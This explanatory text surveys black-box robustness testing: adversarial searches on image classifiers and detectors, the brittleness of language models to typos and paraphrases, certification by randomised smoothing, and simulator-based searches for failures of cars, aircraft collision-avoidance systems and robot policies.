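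An estimate from only a few directions is very noisy. For a short step of fixed length, it reduces the margin by roughly $\sqrt{n/d}$ of what the exact gradient would achieve, where $n$ is the number of directions and $d$ is the number of values. With 50 directions and 150,528 values, that is about 1.8%. However, the tester can take about 3,000 of these steps with the queries needed for one complete estimate, and can correct course after each. Coarse patterns also help. With 3,072 values instead of 150,528, a step based on the same 100 queries achieves about 13% of the reduction from the best possible step within those patterns.

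### Searching with labels alone

When the system returns only a label, there is no slope to measure. The tester can still work at the decision boundary, where the label changes. A typical search runs as follows:

1. Find any image with a different label, such as the original buried in heavy noise.
2. Halve the line between this image and the original repeatedly, each time keeping the half that contains the change of label. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length.
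3. Apply small random changes at the boundary and record which of them produce the original label. Averaging the changes on each side shows roughly which way the boundary faces.
4. Move along the boundary towards the original image, locate the boundary again, and repeat.

The perturbation shrinks as the search proceeds, and the size of the smallest one found is an upper limit on $r^*$. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) search for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. They use the trend of earlier steps to predict the next direction, and their method needed fewer queries than 13 others on two standard image datasets.

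*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) considers much smaller budgets, below 100 queries, where a poor starting direction is difficult to correct. To get a better start, a tester can find a harmful perturbation on a surrogate, a similar model whose weights are available, and try it on the system under test. How well this works depends on how alike the two models are.

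A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of robustness. Cohen and colleagues recount that many defences that seemed to work against known attacks later failed against stronger ones.

### Coloured patches and missing screws

Noise adjusted pixel by pixel rarely occurs in a workshop, so a tester interested in natural faults can search a much smaller set of plausible changes. Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) did this in *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* for a robot that the Danish Technological Institute is developing to refurbish old laptops. The robot uses an object detector to find screws, and a wrong detection can lead it to damage the laptop.

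PROBE adds a soft-edged patch of colour to the image, similar to a change in lighting or a worn surface. Seven numbers describe the patch: two for its position, one each for its radius and the softness of its edge, and three for the shifts in blue, green and red. Each colour can shift by at most 48 of the 255 levels.

PROBE starts with 40 random patches, then combines and alters the best ones to make new patches, for 500 generations. It selects for small, faint patches that lower the detector's confidence in the correct objects and reduce the overlap between the detected and true positions. These aims conflict, so PROBE keeps a set of patches that balance them differently instead of a single best patch. One run takes 20,000 queries per image. The researchers ran it ten times per image and gave random search the same budget.

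| What the detector's training images showed | Harmful patches, PROBE | Harmful patches, random search |
|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 26.3% | 9.9% |
| Screws and objects that are not screws | 23.3% | 6.4% |
| A wider set that included screw fixtures | 10.4% | 1.5% |

The percentages are shares of the patches that each method produced, so they compare search methods and detectors. They are not failure probabilities for the robot, and they do not measure how many images had at least one harmful patch. PROBE's harmful patches were smaller or fainter than those from random search.

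The images in the table came from the detectors' own training data, which probably makes the detectors look better than they are. On 25 separate images, PROBE's rates for the three detectors were 42.9%, 37.3% and 15.2%. The researchers also used these images to test how well a surrogate works. Patches found on the second detector caused the first to fail 29.8% of the time, but patches found on the first caused the third to fail only 0.8% of the time. A tester who had used the first detector as a surrogate would have greatly underestimated the third one's sensitivity.

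### Several perturbations at once

On a wet night, a camera's images may be dark, blurred and noisy at once. If each of these three perturbations has six levels, including zero, there are $6^3 = 216$ combinations. Testing every combination on 10,000 images takes 2.16 million queries.

Perturbations can interact, so accuracy under several at once can't always be predicted from accuracy under each one. A lane detector may work in fog and with motion blur, yet fail when both occur. If perturbations acted independently, a tester could multiply the separate accuracies. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which accuracy is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under three separate perturbations, giving a prediction of 0.504 for all three together. Multiplying raw accuracies also counts errors that occur on unchanged inputs more than once. One detector in the study had an accuracy of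 82.2% on unchanged images, so the product for three harmless perturbations would be 56%.

TestifAI, the paper's tool, instead runs the 91 combinations with at most two active perturbations. It then trains a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, on the results to predict accuracy for the other 125. It also ends each test early once the accuracy estimate has settled.

Arif and colleagues tried this on four image tasks and one text task and checked the predictions by running every combination. More than 90% of the predictions were within 0.1 of the measured accuracy, and the method saved 60% to 80% of the queries. The aggregate error was below 7%, but it reached 0.109 when every perturbation was at level 3 or above. Predictions are thus least reliable for the severe combinations, where a tester most expects failures, so some of those are worth running directly. All these figures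 are averages over inputs and don't measure how many inputs have a harmful combination.

### Typing errors, stray quotation marks and new wording

Because text has no natural equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel, researchers test a language model's sensitivity by changing the spelling, layout or wording of its input in ways that should leave the correct answer unchanged. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), an earlier study found a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model.

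*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with four groups of changes to the prompt. Word-level changes include typing errors, extra spaces, and split or merged words. Padding adds five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the prompt. Added context can be a persona or an emotional phrase. Paraphrases reword the question. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the unchanged prompts to the most damaging change in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

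| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The large commercial models were nearly as sensitive to word-level changes as the smallest model in the table, but much less sensitive to padding. The typing errors were severe, since the default setting gives each word a 50% chance of being changed. Still, a model used as a judge flagged only 5 of 2,400 changed questions as having lost information needed for the answer, and its verdicts matched those of human experts 94% of the time. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions easier by putting them into standard language.

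The drops from a single perturbation were large enough to change the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. A difference of two or three points between models may therefore depend on how the benchmark's designers happened to format the questions.

Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the form of the prompt. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question and $P$ the perturbation. The variance of $Y$ splits into two parts:

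$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big].$$

The first part arises because some questions are harder than others, and the second because the answer to the same question changes between versions of the prompt. The model's brittleness score is the second part's share of the total.

For example, suppose a model always gets 80 of 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and gets the other 10 right in half of their versions. Its accuracy is 0.85, so the total variance is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Each of the 10 unstable questions has a variance of 0.25 and the rest have zero, so the average over all 100 questions is 0.025. The brittleness score is 0.025 / 0.1275, or about 20%.

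Most of the open-weight models scored roughly 50%, and the commercial models scored more than 25%. These scores are upper limits, because the researchers ran each prompt only once and some answers might have changed even with an identical prompt.

The scoring method can increase the apparent sensitivity. Some multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the text of each option, instead of asking it to write an answer. This favours familiar wording. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) replaced only the correct option with the paraphrase to which a small model assigned the highest probability, and that model's accuracy on a science test rose by about 8 points. Giving every option its most probable wording made the comparison fairer. Brittlebench avoids this problem on its multiple-choice tests by asking for the letter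 of the chosen option.

### When accuracy holds steady and answers change

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models reworded questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They discarded paraphrases that were too close to the original or that failed either of two automatic checks on meaning. Human reviewers then judged 92% to 98% of a sample to be equivalent. The models ran with deterministic settings to limit random variation.

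Accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points. Individual answers changed much more often. The researchers compared each model's result on the original question with its most common result across all the wordings, and called the share of questions on which the two differed the mismatch rate. If every answer is marked either right or wrong, the change in accuracy $\Delta A$ and the mismatch rate $M$ are

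$$\Delta A = g - l, \qquad M = g + l,$$

where $g$ is the share of questions that go from wrong to right and $l$ the share that go from right to wrong. Gains and losses cancel in the accuracy figure but add up in the mismatch rate.

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o's accuracy was 79.2% both on the original questions and when the researchers used its most common result. The mismatch rate was 9.7%, so about 4.9% of the questions must have gone from wrong to right and an equal share from right to wrong.

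On the factual benchmarks, a model could also decline to answer, so a mismatch might be a switch between a wrong answer and no answer. GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, changed by only 0.1 points, but its mismatch rate was 13.9%. Small Qwen 3 models had the highest mismatch rates across all models and benchmarks, at about 23%.

A stricter measure counts a question as correct only if the model answers every wording correctly. This corresponds to the share of inputs with no known harmful perturbation. Faghih and colleagues found that this figure was consistently below ordinary accuracy, while the share of questions answered correctly in at least one wording was above it, in some cases by about 30 points. Each additional wording can only lower the strict figure and raise the generous one, and it gives a model that guesses another chance to be right once. Testers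 should therefore report how many wordings they used.

Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were generally more consistent. But reasoning does not always help with typing errors. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one character in 10% of the words of each prompt and measured accuracy on four benchmarks. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% when they replaced letters with those on neighbouring keys, and to 85.8% when they swapped adjacent letters. With reasoning switched on, it fell from 90.5% to 75.8% and 81.8% respectively.

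Adding filler such as "um" had almost no effect on the models in the main experiments, so longer prompts do not explain the losses. The researchers attribute the losses mainly to misspelled words reaching a model as different and often unusual series of tokens. Part of the drop may not be model error, because a typing error in a number can change the correct answer, and damaged numbers caused most of the failures on a set of school mathematics problems. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so these figures may not hold for current systems.

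### A guarantee from adding noise

Unlike a search for adversarial inputs, randomised smoothing can prove robustness, and it needs only the model's predicted labels. But the proof applies to a new classifier built around the original, not the original itself.

The method of Cohen and colleagues starts with any classifier $f$. To classify an image $x$, the smoothed classifier $g$ adds random noise to many copies of it, runs $f$ on each copy, and returns the most common label. Formally,

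$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c} \; \Pr\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where $\eta$ is noise drawn independently for every value from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

To find a distance within which $g$ cannot change its answer at $x$, the tester takes these steps:

1. Run $f$ on 100 noisy copies of $x$ and note the most common label.
2. Run $f$ on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that label appears.
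3. From the count, calculate a lower bound $\underline{p}$ on the label's true probability under noise. Cohen and colleagues use a bound that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If $\underline{p}$ is at most 0.5, give no guarantee. Otherwise, the guaranteed L2 radius is

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It gives the point below which a standard normal variable falls with the stated probability. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\underline{p} = 0.99$, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.326$ and

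$$R = 0.5 \times 2.326 \approx 1.16.$$

The proof considers the least favourable classifier that would be consistent with the result. Suppose all the tester knows is that $f$ returns the label "cat" for at least 99% of noisy copies of $x$. If an attacker moves the image by a distance $r$, the cloud of noisy copies moves too. Among all classifiers that satisfy the 99% condition, the one that loses the most "cat" answers has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the move. For that classifier, the probability of "cat" after the move is

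$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

At $r = 1.0$ this probability is $\Phi(2.326 - 2) \approx 0.63$, so "cat" still has a majority. At $r = 1.16$ it falls to one half, and beyond that the guarantee ends. No analysis of the same information could guarantee a larger radius, because the least favourable classifier would change its answer beyond 1.16.

A radius of 1.16 allows 100 of the image's 150,528 values to change by about 30 brightness levels each, but if all of them change, it allows less than one level each. The guarantee is useful against concentrated changes and almost useless for a uniformly brighter photograph. It also ensures only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct.

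The number of noisy copies needed rises quickly with the guaranteed radius. If every copy receives the same label, 688 copies are enough for a bound of 0.99 at 99.9% confidence, but a radius of $4\sigma$, which is 2.0 in the example, takes about 100,000. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, certifying one image took 110 seconds. The smoothed classifiers gave a correct answer with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of images, at least 1.0 for 37%, and at least 2.0 for 19%.

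The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier $g$, so the original classifier $f$ can still give a different answer. For example, $f$ could return "cat" for every image except $x$, which it labels "dog". Noisy copies of $x$ almost never equal $x$, so $g$ returns "cat" for $x$ with a large guaranteed radius, even though $f$ returns "dog". A hospital that certifies the smoothed version of an X-ray classifier but sends its images to the original has no guarantee for any of them.

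The guarantee applies only if the product adds the noise and takes the vote every time it is used. With 100 noisy copies per image, this took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds per image, but the classifier declined to answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. They had trained the original classifier on noisy images, which an outside tester usually cannot do. A classifier not trained on such noise may label the noisy copies inconsistently, which leaves a small guaranteed radius or none.

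## How do testers search a simulator for the failures of vehicles, aircraft and robots?

A self-driving car's outputs affect its later inputs, whereas an image classifier handles each image separately. If the car brakes slightly late, it ends up closer to the vehicle ahead and has less time for its next decision. A collision results from a sequence of decisions and from what other drivers and pedestrians do in the meantime. Recorded camera images cannot reproduce this, because they stay the same whatever the car does.

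Real trials can reveal failures, but they are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, note that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show with statistical confidence that an automated car's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers. Closed tracks are safer but still slow. When Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a car turning right while a pedestrian hesitates in the road, about eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half-day for some 25 runs. In a simulator, the team ran 1,294 variations of it.

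### One simulated run

During a simulated test, these steps repeat until the run ends:

1. A search program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian who stops halfway across the road.
2. The simulator works out how the surroundings change and what the sensors would report.
3. The system under test receives these readings and returns an action, such as braking.
4. The simulator applies the action.

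After the run, a monitoring program calculates how close the system came to violating the safety property. The search program uses that number to choose the disturbances for the next run.

Even a short simulation allows far too many sequences of events to test them all. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, simulate a junction where another driver can do one of seven things every 0.18 seconds: carry on as expected, speed up or slow down by a medium or a large amount, switch the turn signal, or change their mind about turning. Nine seconds of driving contain 50 steps, which gives $7^{50}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{42}$, possible sequences for that one driver.

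### Turning a safety rule into a number

The monitor often reports the miss distance, which is the smallest distance between the two vehicles during a run, and the search program looks for disturbances that make it smaller. If the monitor reported only "collision" or "no collision", the program could not tell which of the runs without a collision came closest to one.

Many safety rules involve more than one distance, or depend on timing. Testers can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In their survey, Corso and colleagues write the aircraft separation rule of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically as

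$$\psi = \Box\,\neg\,(d_h < 500 \,\wedge\, d_v < 100),$$

where $d_h$ and $d_v$ are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet, $\Box$ means "always", $\neg$ means "not" and $\wedge$ means "and".

The robustness value $\rho$ of a run says by how much the run satisfies or violates the formula. To calculate it, a program replaces each comparison with a margin, so $d_h < 500$ becomes $500 - d_h$. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "not" reverses the sign, and "always" takes the smallest value over time. For the aircraft rule this gives

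$$\rho = \min_t \; \max\big(d_h(t) - 500,\; d_v(t) - 100\big).$$

A positive $\rho$ means the aircraft kept the rule, and a negative $\rho$ means they broke it. The table shows five moments from an invented encounter.

| Time (s) | $d_h$ (ft) | $d_v$ (ft) | $d_h - 500$ | $d_v - 100$ | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 300 | 5,500 | 200 | 5,500 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 220 | 2,500 | 120 | 2,500 |
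| 20 | 900 | 150 | 400 | 50 | 400 |
| 25 | 400 | 160 | −100 | 60 | 60 |
| 30 | 700 | 90 | 200 | −10 | 200 |

The smallest number in the last column is 60, so $\rho = 60$ and the aircraft followed the rule. At 25 seconds they were too close horizontally, but their vertical separation was 60 feet more than required. If a disturbance reduced that separation from 160 to 80 feet, $\rho$ would fall to −20 and the search would have found a violation.

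A foot of vertical separation matters more than a foot of horizontal separation, so a tester might divide each margin by its limit. The larger margin is then 0.6 at 25 seconds and 0.4 at 30 seconds, which makes 30 seconds the most dangerous moment. This scaling doesn't affect whether a run breaks the rule, but it would guide a search towards different changes.

Straight-line miss distance can also be misleading. Two aircraft at the same point on the map, one 150 feet above the other, comply with the separation rule even though they are only 150 feet apart. If they are 480 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet vertically, they break the rule, although the straight-line distance between them is about 488 feet.

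### Five ways to search

Random search draws disturbances from the operational distribution and runs the simulator with them. It needs no measure of danger and can't get stuck in a local optimum, but it is impractical when failures are very rare. If one run in 100,000 fails, a tester needs 100,000 runs on average to see the first failure.

An evolutionary search combines and alters disturbance trajectories, much as PROBE did with colour patches. It needs only the final number from each run, so it works with almost any simulator. It can get stuck on a near miss that no small change makes worse, even though a very different scenario would cause a crash. Simulated annealing reduces this problem by sometimes continuing from a less dangerous scenario. Both methods search over complete trajectories, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the run.

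Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far. For every untested scenario, the model predicts how dangerous it will be and how uncertain that prediction is. The method then runs a scenario that has a high predicted danger or a very uncertain prediction. This is useful if each run takes minutes or hours, or if repeated runs give different results. It works best when a few numbers describe the scenario. The pedestrian test of Fremont and colleagues had three: when the pedestrian started walking, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. A scenario with a separate disturbance at each of 50 steps would usually have too many.

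Tree search builds a run step by step and reuses promising beginnings. If an early turn brings two aircraft close together, the program can try many continuations from that point. The simulator must be able to return to an earlier moment, by restoring a saved state or replaying the same steps exactly. In long runs, the tree can become too large to explore.

Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule that selects a disturbance for each situation. It can handle long runs because it does not have to store complete trajectories. It also tolerates randomness in the simulator, but it usually needs to read the state of the simulated surroundings. Corso and colleagues add that it can require many runs and that training is sometimes fragile.

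### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure, not just any failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. They treated the choice of disturbances as a game with many moves. The state $s_t$ describes the aircraft and the collision-avoidance system at step $t$, and the action is a disturbance $x_t$, which has probability density $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ in that state. The goal is

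$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that } s_T \in E,$$

where $T$ is the final step and $E$ is the set of failure states. The product is the likelihood of the whole sequence of disturbances.

To turn this into a learning problem, the researchers gave each step a reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure,}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one,}\\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

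$R_E$ is a fixed bonus for reaching a failure, and $d$ is the miss distance. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product above, so among runs that end in a failure, the most likely one gets the highest total. Among runs without a failure, the penalty $-d$ favours near misses. If the bonus is large enough, any failure scores higher than any near miss. A worse collision earns no extra reward, so once the search has found a failure, it looks for more likely ways to reach one.

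The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with a hidden internal state that an ordinary tree search could not read or restore. Lee and colleagues therefore had the search choose random seeds instead of disturbances. A seed is a number that determines a random-number generator's output, so replaying the same seeds reproduces the same run exactly. The sequence of seeds so far can stand in for the hidden state. The simulator still has to output the likelihood of each step, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred.

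Each round of the search works as follows:

1. Restart the encounter and follow seeds that are already in the tree. At each point, pick the seed with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}.$$

2. Now and then, add a new seed at a point instead of reusing an old one.
3. On reaching a point that is not in the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds.
4. Add up the rewards, update $Q$ for the seeds used, and save the run if it is the best so far.

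Here $s$ is the sequence of seeds so far and $x$ is the next seed. $Q(s,x)$ is the average total reward that followed this choice in earlier rounds, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$, and $N(s,x)$ is the number of times the search picked $x$ after $s$. The square root gives a bonus to seeds that the search has rarely tried, and $c$ sets how large that bonus is. The search tried at most about $0.5\,N(s)^{0.85}$ different seeds after each $s$. After 2,000 rounds, this limit allows about 320 different first steps, so the search can return to the promising ones several times.

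### Near collisions between simulated aircraft

The disturbances in these experiments were the pilots' own manoeuvres. Pilots obeyed every instruction from ACAS X, with a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones. The researchers drew starting positions for two aircraft from a statistical model of US radar data, selecting those likely to lead to a near collision.

The search found near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Given the same computing time, random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters. The researchers could not tell whether near collisions were impossible in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters or the search had missed them.

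The 18% measures how well the search works, not how often ACAS X fails. In a separate set of nearly six million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.00017 with a later prototype of ACAS X and 0.00022 with TCAS, the system ACAS X was due to replace.

Several of the failures had an understandable cause. In one encounter, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed altitudes before the pilot responded. The pilot then started climbing from below the other aircraft, which brought the two together. In some encounters between three aircraft, the cause was the messages that coordinate each pair. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others fly around it. In these rare encounters, all three received conflicting messages, and ACAS X gave them all the same climb rate. The development team already knew about this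 problem and was working on it.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS in parallel simulators with the same seeds and rewarded runs in which only one of them failed. They kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starting positions. They found 28 runs in which ACAS X had a near collision and TCAS did not, and 39 in which the reverse happened. TCAS avoided some of the 28 by alerting the pilots earlier. ACAS X alerts later to reduce unnecessary warnings, and these cases showed its designers that the delay could lead to near collisions.

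### Why the search should prefer likely failures

Another driver in the simulation can nearly always cause a crash, for example by swerving from the oncoming lane into the tested car's lane too late for any software to avoid a collision. A search that looks only for collisions may return many such crashes, and engineers can learn little from them about how to improve the system.

The junction simulation of Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer shows how the likelihood term separates ordinary accidents from absurd ones. At each step, the other driver carries on as expected with probability 0.976, speeds up moderately with probability 0.01, and speeds up sharply with probability 0.001. Imagine two ten-step crashes. One needs a single moderate burst of speed, and the other needs five sharp ones. Their likelihoods are

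$$0.01 \times 0.976^{9} \approx 0.0080 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.001^{5} \times 0.976^{5} \approx 8.9 \times 10^{-16}.$$

The simpler crash is about nine trillion times as likely as the other. Both receive the same bonus for a collision, but the logarithms add −4.8 to the simpler crash's reward and −34.7 to the other's.

This ranking is only as accurate as the probabilities used to compute it. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer had no driving data to set theirs, so they assigned lower probabilities to larger disturbances. Some of the ACAS X failures involved a pilot who suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues thought this was even rarer in practice than their model implied, because real pilots receive an early traffic warning that the simulator left out. A likely accident can also be unavoidable. Comparing two systems helps identify the avoidable ones, because if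 one system avoids a collision that the other has, better software could have prevented it.

Adaptive stress testing can also return many versions of the same failure. To find a wider range, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer estimate $v(s)$, the probability that a run will end in a collision from state $s$. They then choose disturbances with probability

$$\pi(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\, v(s')}{v(s)},$$

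where $s'$ is the state that follows disturbance $x$. Suppose speeding up has a probability of 0.01 and leads to a state with a 50% risk of collision, while carrying on has a probability of 0.976 and leads to a 0.1% risk. If the other options carry no risk, $v(s) = 0.005 + 0.000976 \approx 0.0060$. The simulated driver then speeds up in 84% of runs instead of 1%. With exact values of $v$, every run ends in a collision, and each kind of collision appears in proportion to its real likelihood.

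Calculating $v$ for every state is difficult because there are so many states. Each vehicle in their simulation had 900, so two vehicles had 810,000 combinations and five had about $5.9 \times 10^{14}$. The researchers solved the problem for pairs of vehicles and trained a small neural network to combine the answers. In scenarios with two and with five vehicles, this approach found more failures than the methods they compared it with.

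### Testing robot policies in edited photographs

A robot arm guided by cameras is harder to simulate than two distant aircraft because its policy, the learned rule that turns images into movements, may react to the colour of a tablecloth or the shadow of a cup. Building a simulator that looks realistic enough can take months.

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, start from real photographs instead. An image-editing model changes one thing in each picture, such as the lighting, the table's colour or its height, and a vision-language model discards edits that do not match the instruction. A detector then measures how far each edited image is from familiar ones, as represented inside the policy. The researchers set its threshold so that the share of normal images it flags equals the robot's normal failure rate. The predicted success rate under a change $f$ is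 then

$$R_f \approx 1 - \alpha_f,$$

where $\alpha_f$ is the share of edited images that the detector flags. If it flags 90 of 100 pictures of a raised table, the method predicts success in 10% of attempts.

The detector reads the policy's internal representation, so the method is not strictly a black-box test. It also runs no simulation, because it uses only the first moment of each attempt. Still, the team checked it against more than 500 trials on a real arm, covering 12 changes and two policies that each succeeded about 65% of the time under normal conditions. Some effects were hard to guess. For one policy, changing the table height by a few centimetres cut success to about 10%, but a person standing close to the table made little difference.

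| | Policy that combines planned and learned movements | Policy with learned movements only |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between predicted and real success rates | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average prediction error | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Each real success rate came from only about 20 attempts, so chance alone could produce an average error of up to about 0.09. The predictions for the first policy were therefore about as accurate as the trials could show, while those for the second were clearly worse. After the team retrained the first policy with data from the three conditions predicted to be worst, its success rate in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold.

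The method cannot detect changes that are invisible in a picture, such as a heavier object in the same packaging. Edits can also be unrealistic. For instance, the editing model changed the lighting without changing the shadows.

### Testing robot policies inside generated video

Video models can generate the sequence of events for a test. For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team further trained its Veo 2 video model on recordings of robots. The model takes the current view from four cameras and the robot's planned movements, and generates the next images. The robot's policy responds to those images with new movements, and the loop continues for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

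The team compared eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and ran over 1,600 real trials in the whole study. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but its success rates were too low. To measure errors in ranking, the team used the mean maximum rank violation:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{the simulator puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}\}.$$

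$R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $n$ is the number of policies. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 50% of real trials and in 50%, 30% and 40% of simulated ones. The simulator ranks the last two in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 0.1, so the MMRV is $(0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 \approx 0.07$. That is close to the ideal value of zero, although the second policy's simulated success rate is only half its real one.

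The team also edited scenes to include hazards. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand next to the block. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard. Both behaviours recurred when the team recreated the scenes with real props. Two examples don't establish how often simulated failures recur in reality, but they show that a generated video can expose a real hazard without endangering anyone.

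Other learned simulators also reproduce rankings well. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between simulated and real scores for eight policies, using 100 hours of computing time on one type of graphics processor. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), the correlation was also strong, but in most tasks the policies did slightly better in simulation than in reality. Veo instead underestimated success, so a tester cannot apply one standard correction to simulated success rates.

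Average scores in simulation and reality can correlate highly even if different scenes cause the failures. A policy could fail in 20% of simulated trials and 20% of real ones, with no scene causing a failure in both. This may not matter for choosing the better policy, but it does for finding particular dangers, especially because video models can generate events that would not really happen. In one Veo run, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

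### Does the failure belong to the simulator?

A simulated failure might come from a flaw in the simulator rather than in the system under test. Lambertenghi and colleagues call failures caused by the simulator false alarms. The opposite error, false confidence, occurs when the simulator is less demanding than reality and misses a real failure.

Fremont and colleagues tested Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in simulation and then in a real car. About 2% of their 1,294 simulated cases broke the rule that the centres of the car and the pedestrian must stay more than 2.5 metres apart. They ran two of these cases, and five that had kept the rule, several times each on a track with a pedestrian dummy.

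| Result in simulation | Broke the rule on the track | Kept the rule on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule (2 cases) | 5 runs | 3 runs |
| Kept the rule (5 cases) | 1 run | 14 runs |

Five of the eight track runs based on simulated failures were also unsafe. In one of them, the car hit the dummy after Apollo had failed to detect it for at least a second. With only eight runs, the true share of unsafe runs could be from about a quarter to nine-tenths, even if the runs are treated as independent. But if 2% of randomly chosen track runs were unsafe, a day of 25 such runs would more likely than not have produced no failures.

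The unsafe run in the second row is more worrying. The car and pedestrian never came closer than 5.85 metres in simulation, but on the track the distance fell to 1.94 metres. The robustness value alone did not predict this, since another case with a smaller simulated margin stayed safe in all three of its track runs. However, the team had already labelled the unsafe case marginal, because small changes to its timing led to failures in the simulator. A tester should therefore check slight variations of a scenario as well as the scenario's own score.

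Later studies of other machines give similar results. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) repeated six simulated drone failures in real flights, and four recurred. The other two involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that the simulator modelled poorly. The drone's developers had found only one of the failures in 18 months, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of flights. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), practitioners said that the failures found by an automated search matched those they had seen on real robots, though this was their judgement and not a count.

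Tests that pass in simulation but fail in the real world also appear to be common. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) compared simulated and physical results for the same perturbations. Simulation caught 67% of the perturbations that made the physical robot leave its permitted area, but another 28 had looked harmless in simulation. Possible reasons include friction, sensor noise and lighting that the simulator did not reproduce.

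The usual reply to the objection is that testers should use simulation only to choose what to test in reality. A false alarm then wastes only one real trial. But this does nothing about false confidence, because nobody repeats a scenario that seemed safe. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) found failures on a small physical car that never appeared in simulation. It suggests also running real trials of some scenarios that passed in simulation, starting with those in which the driving network was least certain.

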